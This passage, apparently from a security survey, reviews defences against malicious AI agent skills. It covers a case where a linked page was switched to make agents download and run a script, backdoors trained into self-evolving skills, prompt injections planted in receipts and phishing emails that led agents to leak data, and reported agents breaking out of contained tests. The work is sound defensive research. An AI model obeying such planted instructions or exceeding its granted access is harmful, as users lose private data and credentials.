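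Reviewers have to confirm, among other things, that the skill's stated purpose justifies any access to files, commands or the network. A well-hidden backdoor could pass this review. But unlike a private test against a public scanner, each attempt to fool a reviewer leaves a record, and the attacker may lose an established account.

A company can keep its own list of approved skills. Trail of Bits publishes a reviewed collection, skills-curated, as a starting point. It also notes that Anthropic lets organisations manage which plugins (bundles that can include skills) their Claude Cowork and web users have.

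A listing in an open registry offers much less assurance. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a malware operation with about 7,600 GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. They appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues.

### What registries and agents supported by late 2026

ClawHub has moved some way towards curation. Every published skill has a skill card listing its publisher and source, and OpenClaw says the registry verifies these details rather than relying on the publisher's description. IT Brief New Zealand reports that ClawHub's reviewing system uses provenance, moderation history and scanner results to label a skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

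| Product | Main support for provenance |
|---|---|
| gh skill | Pinning, hashes of the source folder, optional immutable releases |
| NVIDIA's catalogue | Signatures, skill cards, review before publication |
| ClawHub | Skill cards with verified publisher and source |
| skills.sh installer | Lockfile with source and hash |
| Claude Cowork and web | Plugins managed by the user's organisation |

Pinning is the easiest of these for an ordinary user to adopt, because gh skill installs skills for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, among others. GitHub warns that it doesn't verify the skills. Signatures are less common. NVIDIA calls its own signing a public experiment, and says that many registries can identify who uploaded a skill but far fewer let users check the files cryptographically after download.

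The tools aren't always compatible. When gh skill installs a skill, it writes the repository, version and source hash into the header of SKILL.md, so any copy includes this information. This is convenient for updates, but it isn't proof of origin, because anyone who edits the file can edit the record too. Adding the record also changes a file that NVIDIA's signature covers, so a strict signature check on the installed copy would presumably fail even though nobody had tampered with it.

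### Skills that depend on other skills

Checking a skill's publisher is not enough if the skill brings in material from others. The expense skill might call a currency skill, which installs a software package, which needs several more. For ordinary software, the standard remedy is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything a program includes. Conventional tools build these lists from dependency files, but skills often state their dependencies in plain English or not at all.

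*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDepAnalyzer (SDA), a tool that reconstructs the list of a skill's dependencies. SDA first separates the header of SKILL.md from the body and collects every possible reference to another skill, a software package or an outside service. It then checks the evidence for each. An installation command is enough to establish a package dependency. If the text only mentions a package, SDA looks for an exact match in the public package registry and checks whether the surrounding words suggest that the skill needs it. For another skill, SDA compares the repository and path as well as the name. It keeps doubtful matches as notes and leaves them out of the dependency graph.

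SDA then repeats the process for each skill it has found and looks up the other packages that each package requires. It keeps a list of visited skills so that it doesn't loop forever when two skills refer to each other. It records outside services but can't trace their dependencies. The result is a SkillBOM, a bill of materials that lists skills, packages and services as separate components. Existing software tools can read it because it is compatible with the two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX.

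Jia and colleagues tested SDA on 500 skills in which two researchers had identified 1,586 dependencies. SDA found 98% of them, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct. A general-purpose language model given the same task found 55%, and 48% of those it reported were correct. Five conventional tools found between 39% and 66% of the package dependencies and couldn't detect the other two kinds of dependency. SDA also found 93% of the dependencies in 100 skills with dependency chains three to five levels deep.

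The team then ran SDA on 1,434,046 skills, about 87% of those listed on skillsmp.com on 6 June 2026. More than a third (36.6%) depended on at least one other skill, package or service, but only 1.4% had a header field for declaring dependencies. Only 20% gave a version number. Names were also a poor guide to origin. 58.7% of skills shared a name with another skill, and nearly all the shared names belonged to skills with different contents. A user who asks an agent to install a skill by name alone may therefore get a different skill written by someone else. A reliable record of a skill's origin must also include the repository, the path and a hash.

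Across the collection, skills inherited about 72% of their packages on npm (the main JavaScript registry) and 73% of those on PyPI (its Python equivalent) from other skills they reused, so a reviewer who read only the top-level skill wouldn't see these inherited packages. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 declared three skill dependencies and no packages, yet its full dependency graph contained 1,754 packages.

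SDA also connected 194 skills to ones that security companies had publicly reported as malicious, 26 of them only through a dependency. Copies of one reported skill were still in a public repository, and the team notified the developers. Another 3,413 skills used axios, a package that attackers had previously compromised, and all but 68 inherited it. These skills may not have received the compromised version, but Jia and colleagues found installation instructions that didn't require a particular version, so a user would get whichever one was available that day.

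They recommend that registries require a manifest listing all three kinds of dependency, that installers offer an audit command to report known problems anywhere in the dependency graph, and that developers keep lockfiles for the skills they reuse. These measures would help a registry find everything affected by a newly discovered bad skill, but they wouldn't reveal a danger between skills that don't refer to each other. Neither the expense skill nor the message skill appears in the other's SkillBOM, so finding the risk between them requires analyzing their capabilities together.

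### AIR's experiment

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how a skill can become harmful without any change to its package. It built a skill described as a way to create a landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted it to a marketplace repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it within days, and the skill then appeared as popular as the repository itself. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

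The package contained no malicious code. It told the agent to set up Stitch by following documentation on an outside page, at an address AIR controlled. At first, the link led to the real documentation, and scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and on skills.sh all passed the skill. Once people had installed it, AIR changed the page to tell the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or steal data.

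AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on company accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this figure, and AIR used its report to promote a managed skill marketplace it was launching. The method is better supported. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission and its review on GitHub and found the skill still in the repository in September, three months after AIR's report.

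This skill would have passed lockfile, pinned-commit and signature checks, since its files never changed. A hash of the linked page would have caught the switch. The reviewer would record the hash when approving the skill, and the agent would check the page against it each time it fetched the instructions. But legitimate documentation changes often, and each change would block the skill until someone approved the new text. It would be simpler to copy the setup instructions into the package, where the signature covers them, and to pin the software they install.

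Checking who owned the page could have stopped the skill even before the switch. The address wasn't Google's, and a reviewer who compared it with Stitch's official address would have noticed. The maintainers evidently didn't make that comparison or didn't act on it. Curation works only if reviewers verify the publisher behind every outside address in a skill.

### Skills with their own models, and skills that agents write

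Some skills include a small machine-learning model. BadSkill, a research attack, hides the backdoor in that model and leaves nothing suspicious in the instructions or scripts. Hashes and signatures work normally on model files, and NVIDIA's signature format was developed for AI models. But a reviewer can't read a model's numbers as code, so the review before signing is much weaker. Useful provenance would have to include who trained the model, on what data and by what process. Even then, a dishonest trainer could sign a backdoored model, and the signature would verify.

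Agents can also write skills from their own experience. After a series of tasks, a second model reads the traces, extracts methods that seemed to work and adds them to a skill. There is no unknown publisher, which should make it easier to trust the skill by its origin. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) tests whether an attacker can still plant a backdoor when limited to submitting tasks and reading the answers, like any other user, with no access to the skill or to the model that updates it.

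Two systems for writing skills were tested, each with four language models, on question answering, office documents and spreadsheets. The average attack success rate ranged from 46% to 71%, depending on the system and the model. Skills developed from ordinary tasks never performed the harmful action. In one example, the finished skill would edit an invoice as requested, but when a trigger phrase appeared, it would also replace the payment account with the attacker's.

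If the company signed that skill, the signature would correctly identify the company's own system as its author, but it wouldn't show whose tasks led to each rule. Luo and colleagues note that some of these systems combine traces without distinguishing the users they came from. Provenance for a self-written skill would therefore need to link every rule to the runs that produced it and the people who requested them. A reviewer could then see that a rule about payment accounts came from one outside user, and remove it before the agent used the skill for anyone else.

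## The case for restricting what a skill can do

Scanning and provenance both depend on someone judging a skill correctly before it runs. Supporters of restriction accept that some malicious skills will pass every check, and try to limit the damage those skills can do. If the expense skill can read only the receipts folder and can't connect to the internet, a backdoor in it can't upload the user's passwords. Nobody has to find the trigger first, so a trigger that occurs once in a million runs gives the attacker no advantage.

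*Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, a report by the security firm CertiK, makes the fullest case for restricting what a skill can do. It covers OpenClaw and ClawHub as they stood in March 2026. CertiK uploaded a skill that looked ordinary but contained an exploitable flaw. One of ClawHub's checks marked it suspicious and another hadn't finished, yet the skill installed without a meaningful warning, and CertiK used it to run a program on the test machine. Although CertiK offers a skill scanner itself, it concluded that agent platforms should run third-party skills in a sandbox by default and enforce separate permissions for each skill, not that ClawHub needed a better scanner. It points to Apple, which reviews apps but also confines each one on the device, so an app that gets past review still has limited access.

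### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ in how much a skill still shares with the rest of the computer. The lightest kind runs the skill in an ordinary process, which is a running program with its own memory. By default, a process can open any file its user can open, but the operating system can restrict that access. On Linux, a tool called Bubblewrap can start a process with access to only chosen folders, and can make those folders read-only.

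A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network connections and other processes. It still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a malicious program out. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. It is usually harder to escape from than a container, but it needs more memory and takes longer to start. A third option is WebAssembly, a program format in which code can't open a file or a connection unless the software hosting it supplies a function for doing so.

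Some systems have no such boundary. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) describes Skillware, which runs skill code inside the host program's own process so that each call starts in under 1.2 milliseconds. A malicious skill could share the host's memory. Skillware relies on vetting its skills for now, and an isolated sandbox for unvetted ones is still on its roadmap.

### Files, networks and credentials

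Even a virtual machine offers little protection if it contains the user's whole home folder and an open internet connection, so the administrator also has to decide what the sandbox can reach. A file allow-list might let the expense skill read the receipts folder and write to a reports folder. A network allow-list usually relies on a proxy, a program that handles all of the sandbox's connections and forwards only those to approved addresses. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so a malicious skill can't edit the allow-list.

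Passwords and access keys need separate treatment, because a skill that reads a key once can send it to an attacker to use later. One solution is to keep keys outside the sandbox, with a broker that adds the right key to each request and passes it only to the one service that key is for. A malicious skill can still misuse that service while it is running, but it can't steal the key. This would weaken a common kind of attack. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines.

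### Permissions that skills declare

The skill's author is best placed to write these lists because they know what the skill needs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a strict version of this idea, in which each skill declares the resources it uses and the kind of access it needs to each one. A static check compares the declaration with the package before installation. At runtime, the sandbox gives the skill an unforgeable token for each declared resource and checks every action against the declaration. The skill has no ambient authority, meaning access that a program gets merely because its user has it.

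The current skill format has nothing comparable. Its allowed-tools field lets a skill use the listed tools without approval, but in at least one major agent the skill can still use all the others. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from skillsmp.com and ClawHub in July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declarations left out something the package could do. The field also cannot express access to credentials, which 13% of all the skills appeared to have.

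Developers of phone apps and browser extensions tend to make the opposite mistake and request more access than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has a reason to request more. A skill's author loses nothing by not declaring network access, because the skill can connect anyway. If agents enforced declarations, skill authors would probably over-request too.

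The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because language models inferred each skill's capabilities from its package. The scanner they ran in belongs to Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work, and no outside party has evaluated it. Sandbox runs support the general finding, though. The researchers saw 91 of the declaring skills use a kind of access that the field can express, and 54 of those used a kind they hadn't declared. The researchers suggest that registries have an independent assessor, rather than the skill's author, list each package's capabilities, but they haven't built such a system.

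ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier way of extending a language model that OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, could perform only the operations listed in their manifests. Their code ran on the provider's servers instead of the user's machine. But they took programming expertise to write, couldn't describe long procedures, and had few users. Li, Wu and colleagues see skills as trading constraint for expressiveness, and a strict permission system would partly reverse that trade.

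### Rules for each tool call

Fixed permissions can't take account of what the user wants today. The message skill needs to send messages, but if the user has asked for a message to Dana, it has no reason to write to anyone else. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that makes this distinction by checking each tool call against a policy. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their inputs, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For the request "Send Dana the March total", the rules might be:

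- allow reading files, if the folder is receipts/March
- allow running the script that adds up receipts
- allow sending a message, if the recipient is Dana

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This is a risk, because a planted instruction could persuade the model to propose a harmful rule. Progent therefore uses a logic solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions falls within another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, the solver checks whether

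A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If P′ allows nothing new, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Administrators can send such requests to a person, reject them all or approve them all, and only the last option lets Progent add permissions without review.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough for a person to read. But these attacks arrived in data the agent retrieved, not in an installed skill's instructions. A model that writes policies may have to read SKILL.md to learn which tools a task requires, and then the attacker's text can influence even the first policy.

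*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises further problems. Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop harmful text in the agent's answer. People who write rules by hand make mistakes. Malicious text in a tool's output may lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy. The approval step prevents this only if the approver can recognise a bad change.

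### One message through the layers

Suppose the user makes the request about the March total, and a sentence planted in a receipt tells the agent to send the receipt's bank account number to an outsider. The agent follows the instruction and requests a call to the message skill, with the outsider as the recipient and the account number as the text.

A sandbox around the message skill doesn't stop the call, because sending messages is the skill's job. The file allow-list had to include the receipts so the agent could add them up. The network allow-list includes the message service, where the outsider also has an account, so the connection goes through. The broker adds the access key, and the permission check passes because the message skill has declared that it sends messages. Only the per-call policy blocks the transfer, because it allows messages only to Dana.

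If a backdoor in the expense skill's script tried to upload a receipt to the script author's server, Progent would allow the call to run the script but wouldn't detect the upload. The network allow-list would block the upload, since that server isn't on it. An agent therefore needs both a policy for the calls the model makes and a sandbox for the code those calls start.

Neither would help if the agent put the account number in the message to Dana and the outsider could read the channel it was sent on. Catching that leak requires information-flow tracking from the receipt to the message.

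### One sandbox for all skills, or one for each

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, lists three ways to divide skills among sandboxes. All the skills in a session can share one, each can have its own, or the division can depend on how far the user trusts each skill. A shared sandbox is the simplest, but it has to allow everything that any skill needs. If Rᵢ is the access that skill i needs and the user has K skills, every one of them gets

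R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_K

The expense skill needs the receipts and the message skill needs the network, but neither needs the other's access. If they share a sandbox, a malicious expense skill can send the receipts out by itself, using the network access meant for the message skill. Each new skill can also widen the access of those already installed, even though they haven't changed.

With separate sandboxes, the expense skill gets only R₁ and the message skill only R₂. The expense skill sends the total to the message skill through a mediator, a program outside both sandboxes that checks what it passes on. If the mediator accepts only an amount of money from the expense skill, it would pass on €1,240.50 but block a bank account number. An attacker could still encode a little information in the cents, but couldn't send a whole receipt.

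The language model can undo much of this separation. Sandboxes confine a skill's code, but the agent normally reads the instructions and results of all its skills into one conversation. *SoK* notes that the only boundary for written instructions is which text the model chooses to follow, and that prompt injection regularly gets through it. A model that has read the account number off a receipt can pass it to the message skill without either script breaking a rule. To prevent this, a developer would also have to run each skill in a separate model session and let only values checked by the mediator pass between sessions. That would make the agent considerably clumsier at tasks that combine skills.

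### Tests on malicious skills

Few researchers have measured how well restriction works against malicious skills. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *SkillGuard*. SkillGuard gives each skill a list of permissions, called a manifest, and intercepts every tool call before it runs. It works out which permission the call requires and checks any conditions on that permission, such as a limit to the project folder. Shell commands can do almost anything, so a second model reads each command and the scripts it starts, and lists the access they need. SkillGuard blocks the command if the policy doesn't allow all of that access, or if the analysis fails.

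Pan and colleagues tested three agents, with and without SkillGuard, on 50 skills from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs harmless skills with versions containing malicious instructions. Some of those instructions blend in with the skill's normal text and others are obvious, and the tests covered both kinds. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded and the share in which the agent completed the user's task despite a blended-in attack.

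| Agent and model | Blended-in attacks | Obvious attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard thus stopped about half of the attacks that would have succeeded, though Codex CLI completed fewer tasks with it. Claude Code's low attack success rates are due less to SkillGuard than to the agent itself, which often refused suspicious instructions or stopped to ask, and sometimes failed to finish complicated tasks, including the attacker's.

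Real users might do better or worse than these figures. The tests approved every declared permission automatically, whereas a person might have refused some. However, two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the harmless version of each skill. Malicious instructions added to an honest skill will often need access that such a manifest doesn't declare, but a dishonest publisher writes both the skill and its manifest and can declare whatever the backdoor needs.

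Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, tested a defence against skills whose code is harmless when installed but which get the agent to rewrite that code during a run. The operating system makes the skill's folder read-only and blocks attempts to copy its code elsewhere. In tests with 300 skills and 12 kinds of harmful behaviour, using an open-weight model in the OpenHands agent, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 41.6% to zero. The harmless versions of all 300 skills still completed their tasks. Telling the model in its standing instructions not to modify skills reduced the rate only to 21.4%.

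The difference between 21.4% and zero is good evidence for enforcing a rule outside the model. But this defence stops only attacks in which a skill rewrites itself, which a skill that is malicious from the start doesn't need to do. The researchers also didn't test it against attackers who had adapted to it. The restriction would disrupt few legitimate skills because they hardly ever change their own code. Only 11 of 15,067 skills had instructions that required it, mostly to fill in settings that a user could supply some other way.

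Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, a paper accepted at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, apply restrictions by rewriting the skill. They start from the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its job requires, and judge this separately for each request. For a user request p, they call an action a over-privileged if

a ∈ T and (¬Auth(a, p) or Unnec(a, p))

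Here T is the set of sensitive actions, such as reading private data, sending data out or running commands. Auth(a, p) means the request authorises the action, and Unnec(a, p) means the task still succeeds without it. SkillScope tests the second condition by rerunning the task without the action. One skill it examined tracks a user's working hours and graphs them. When a user asked to see the graph, the skill also had the agent send the report, details of the computer and its command history to an outside Telegram account.

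SkillScope found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%), and a manual check of 300 of those skills suggests that about 94% of the findings are correct. It then rewrote 95 over-privileged skills so that the agent would take the sensitive steps only when a request called for them. After the rewrite, 13 still misbehaved, and the agents completed all the legitimate tasks in the test. In some of the 13, the agent overlooked the new restriction among the skill's other instructions. In others, SkillScope hadn't fully separated the excessive code from the useful code. Because part of the restriction is text that a model has to follow, it is hard to rule out that an agent will overlook it.

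None of these tests compared a shared sandbox with separate ones, and none used a backdoor whose logic was spread over several skills.

### Harm within permitted access

The access a skill legitimately needs may be enough to cause harm. Pan and colleagues found this in the attacks that SkillGuard missed. One malicious version of an email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. Forwarding requires the same permissions that an email skill needs to send mail. Another attack told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document that the user had asked it to edit, so only the content of the edit was wrong.

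More detailed permissions would fix some of these cases. A rule that limits recipients would stop the forwarding, just as the rule about Dana stops the message to the outsider, but no rule about files or addresses would stop the changed document. An attacker who knows the permission system can also choose a disguise to suit it. For example, the attacker could publish a backup tool, because users expect such a tool to read their files and send them to a server.

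Restriction still narrows the attacker's choices. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues studied, 1,878 of the 6,309 skills showed no sign of needing to run commands, write files, use the network or obtain any other elevated access. An agent could deny those skills all such access with little loss of function, and a backdoor in one of them could then do very little. Another 397 skills could both obtain credentials and send data over the network. The researchers suggest that registries review such combinations by hand, since there are few enough to read.

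### One approval, lasting access

Many permission systems depend on the user's consent, and users give it too broadly. In December 2025, security researchers used a skill to run working ransomware. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, a single approval let the skill read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. The system treated the user's consent to install a useful tool as consent to everything the tool might later do.

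Asking users for approval more often can lead them to stop reviewing the requests. Chen and colleagues point out that users of agents such as Claude Code can approve each file change or allow them all, and that many allow them all to avoid interruptions. People also get used to security warnings and stop reading them.

SkillGuard lets the user allow an action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. Permission for the session keeps the original limits, so approving writes to the project folder doesn't approve writes anywhere else. Progent asks less often, because it asks only when a policy would become more permissive. Neither helps a user who can't tell whether a request is reasonable. Tying each approval to a hash of the skill would also make sense, so that an update can't inherit permission given to an earlier version.

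### Sandboxes that are off or badly configured

A sandbox protects people only if they use it. According to CertiK, OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and administrators decide separately where it runs, which tools the agent may use and which commands may run outside it. A mistake in any of these decisions can leave a gap. CertiK also observes that people abandon sandboxes that break too many skills or ask for confirmation too often. The same limit applies to the modes Claude Code has added since skills first appeared, which isolate files and network access.

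Experts make configuration mistakes too. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be contained.

Li, Wu and colleagues point out that a skill doesn't have to state what access it needs, so neither a user nor an auditor can tell whether a given sandbox is tight enough for it. Without a list of needs, administrators will tend to allow too much, since users complain when a skill fails but not when it has excessive access. CertiK advises using OpenClaw only on machines without sensitive files, credentials or valuable assets until OpenClaw isolates skills more strictly by default.

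## The case for analysing installed skills together

Scanning, signatures and permission lists usually assess one skill at a time. A user may install the expense skill on Monday and the message skill on Friday, and each will be assessed separately, but the agent has both in the same session and can use everything that either can reach. Supporters of joint analysis conclude that the installed skills have to be safe in combination. The same message skill may be harmless on one computer and dangerous on another where a second skill reads bank details.

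Joint analysis also covers harm that doesn't need a dishonest publisher. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an agent with two skills, one that reads an Outlook inbox and one that sends email to any address. The inbox contained a finance chief's message about contract amounts and a phishing email asking for that information. When the user told the agent to check the email and handle what was needed, the agent sent the amounts and the vendors' names to the attacker. When the test was repeated with the sending skill uninstalled, the agent refused. The phishing email had asked for the sending skill by name, so the attacker had to know or guess that the user had installed it. An attacker could base that guess on download counts, which show which skills are popular.

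### The capability-union rule

The simplest joint check adds up what the skills can do. Let Cap(A) be the set of capabilities that skill A has, and let F be a list of forbidden combinations. Skills A and B each pass alone but fail together if some combination f in F meets three conditions:

f ⊄ Cap(A), f ⊄ Cap(B), f ⊆ Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B)

For the running example,

Cap(expense) = {read files}
Cap(message) = {send data over the network}

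If F forbids combining file reading with sending data over the network, neither skill violates it alone, but the two together do. A scanner could apply the same rule to a single skill.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, built a checker that tracks eight capabilities and flags ten forbidden combinations of them, such as access to credentials with outbound network access, or writing files with starting programs. Seven of the ten combinations consist of two capabilities, and the other three each contain one of those seven, so checking skills in pairs is enough to find any set that breaks a rule. A user with 20 skills has 190 pairs, and the checker takes less than a millisecond per installation even with 1,520 skills.

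When a user installs a new skill s, the checker compares the capabilities of the installed set, U, with those of the enlarged set. It reports every forbidden combination f for which

f ⊆ U ∪ Cap(s) and f ⊄ U

It recommends blocking the skill if a new combination is critical, and otherwise gives a warning. Someone who adds the message skill to a computer that has only the expense skill would get a warning, because Wang and colleagues rate the combination of file reading and network access as high but not critical.

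This quick check can miss a new risk after the user has accepted the warning, because U already contains the combination. If the user later installs another file-reading skill from a less reliable publisher, nothing new enters U and the check gives no warning. The checker's slower mode avoids this by listing every risky pair that includes the new skill.

The union rule is also far too broad to use as a ban, because reading files and using the network are among the most common things skills do. After a reviewer checked a sample of the rule's flags, Wang and colleagues estimated that only about one in five was a real risk. The rule shows that a set of skills has the capabilities needed for harm, but it doesn't show that data can get from one skill to the other.

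### Adding order and hand-over

For the bank account number to leak, the expense skill must run before the message skill, the agent must see the number, and the message skill must accept it as text to send. Path-level analysis checks for such sequences using a graph in which each skill is a point and an arrow runs from skill A to skill B if B can use something A produced. It then looks for paths from private data or untrusted content to a forbidden action.

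KnotScryer, the tool that Li, Fu and colleagues built, draws an arrow from one skill to the next only if the packages contain evidence that the first skill's output is of a type the next can use, that the agent can see that output, and that the agent can supply the next skill's input. If the expense skill wrote account numbers only to a private log that the agent never reads, KnotScryer would draw no arrow to the message skill. It also stops following a path where a skill removes the sensitive data or the user explicitly authorises the transfer.

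KnotScryer flagged 612 chains as dangerous among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. In attempts to exploit each chain in three agents, the attack worked in 85.6% of tests with the model GLM-5.1. Simpler methods did much worse. Among 1,062 popular skills, matching risk labels produced 829,462 links and matching data types produced 1,047,207. In tests on random samples of these links, the attack worked 16.5% and 18.2% of the time, respectively.

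KnotScryer reported only 13 chains among the same popular skills, and its strict conditions seem to discard real risks along with false ones. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the agent see the output, the number of chains rose to 126. The attack worked in 40% of tests on these chains, or about 50 working chains per agent, compared with at most 13 under the full conditions. Li, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure what share of all dangerous chains KnotScryer finds. KnotScryer also leaves out data that skills exchange through shared files or the computer's settings.

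*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that does follow shared files. In the paper's example, a backup skill copies login keys into a shared folder. Another author's debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder with its support reports, because that author assumed they would be only diagnostics. Both authors may be honest, and neither skill needs to mention the other. The scanner connects the two by matching the file one skill writes to the file the other reads, then traces what the second skill does with the contents.

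The scanner found two dangerous combinations among 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, and the team built a working attack for each. One links a skill that retrieves conversation history with a skill that posts to Slack, much like the expense and message skills. KnotScryer reported 612 findings in the ClawHub collection, which has about 73 times as many possible pairs, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of skills. The same rate would give about 150 findings there, and the small sample or different standards of proof could easily explain the remaining gap.

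### The three risks in SCR-Bench

One skill can also make the next one dangerous without passing it any private data. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents SCR-Bench, a benchmark that covers three ways skills that are safe alone can cause harm together.

In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. The expense skill might find a receipt with a bank account number, and the message skill might then post it. This is the closest of the three to the union rule, but the order matters, because sending a message before reading the receipts would leak nothing. SCR-Bench counts an attack as successful only if the second skill acts on the item the first one found.

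Trust transfer occurs when a favourable review from one skill makes the agent less careful about the next step. For example, a file-checking skill might describe an add-on for the expense skill as safe, and the agent might install it without checking it further. In authorization confusion, the agent mistakes advice for permission. If the expense skill notes that a payment fits the travel policy, the agent might treat this as the manager's approval and make the payment. The union rule can't represent either risk, because the first skill contributes an opinion and no capability.

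Xie and colleagues define the risk of a path π in a task h as

r(π, h) = a(π, h) × q(π, h)

where a is the probability that the agent follows the path, and q is the probability that following it causes harm. A favourable review can raise both, since the agent becomes more likely to continue and less likely to examine the action.

The table gives the average rate of harmful outcomes across the language models in each test.

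| Risk | Cases | Models | Comparison condition | Skills combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 150 | 9 | 1.4% (acting skill alone) | 33.6% |
| Trust transfer | 401 | 5 | 1.1% (no endorsement) | 83.9% |
| Authorization confusion | 118 | 10 | 15.7% (unrelated context) | 34.0% |

The capability-flow test supports joint analysis most directly, because the team tried each skill separately and both together. When both skills were available and nothing instructed the model to form a harmful chain, the rate of harm ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. On its own, the finding skill never caused harm.

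The trust-transfer result is larger, but it depends on a reviewing skill that endorses a harmful installation. That endorsement would have to be mistaken or dishonest, even if the reviewing skill did nothing harmful itself.

Authorization confusion provides weaker evidence about skills, because more than half of the increase in risky approvals appeared without an upstream skill. Ordinary background related to the decision raised the agent's risky-approval rate from 15.7% to 27.0%, and advice from a skill in strong, approving language brought it to 34.0%. All three tests also used simulated environments, which Xie and colleagues note lack the variety and security policies of real systems.

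Longer paths add to the problem because there are so many of them. A set of 20 skills has 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. If each of N paths had the same small risk r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one caused harm would be

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

If r is one in 10,000, the formula gives about 4% for the pairs and 50% for the triples. Xie and colleagues offer it only as an approximation. Real paths differ greatly in risk, and an agent will never follow most of them.

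### How ChainGuard examines a new skill

An attacker can also publish several skills designed to work together. Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *ColluSkill* and built ChainGuard to detect it. Suppose a user already has the expense skill and asks to install the message skill. In ChainGuard's terms, the message skill is the candidate.

ChainGuard first parses every installed skill, because it has no advance information about which skills might belong to the same attack. From each one, it extracts the name, description, instructions, inputs, outputs, tools, permissions and the conditions under which the skill runs.

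ChainGuard then looks for producers and consumers. A producer creates something that another skill, the consumer, can use, such as a file, a setting, text in the conversation or an event that starts the consumer. ChainGuard checks both directions because the message skill might consume the expense skill's total or produce text that the expense skill later reads. Checking only one direction would miss some combinations, depending on which skill the user installed first.

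ChainGuard uses these links to rebuild the paths that pass through the candidate skill. It ignores other paths, so two risky skills already on the computer can't cause it to reject an unrelated new skill.

ChainGuard then judges what the skills on each path would accomplish together. It checks for harm in the candidate alone, links that lead to a harmful action, and a harmful ability that someone has split among several skills. It treats finding private data and then sending it outside as suspicious. A path from the expense skill to the message skill resembles this sequence, but it also serves the legitimate request to send Dana the March total. The verdict depends on whether the instructions and outputs point to an ordinary report or to the removal of private data.

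If ChainGuard considers the candidate unsafe, it blocks the installation. For a chain W of skills s₁, s₂ and s₃, let Hᵢ be the skills already installed when sᵢ arrives, and let D be 1 for a block and 0 for a pass. The result for the whole chain is

D(W) = max D(sᵢ, Hᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3

A single block at any of the three steps counts as detection, which makes sense because the chain can't work with a part missing. But ChainGuard can detect the complete chain only when the last skill arrives, so it blocks that skill. If a malicious expense skill were designed to misuse a popular message skill, a user who installed the expense skill first would see the legitimate message skill blocked.

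A check at installation also misses skills that come with a project folder, because the user never installs them separately. To cover them, an agent would have to run the analysis whenever its list of skills changes or a skill is updated.

### ChainGuard's results

Zeng and colleagues tested ChainGuard on 200 attack chains of three skills each. They ran it twice on each candidate skill, once alone and once with the installed skills as context. The evasion rate is the share of chains in which all three skills passed.

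| | Evasion rate | Harmless workflows passed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate alone | 69.0% | 99.7% |
| With installed skills | 22.5% | 99.5% |

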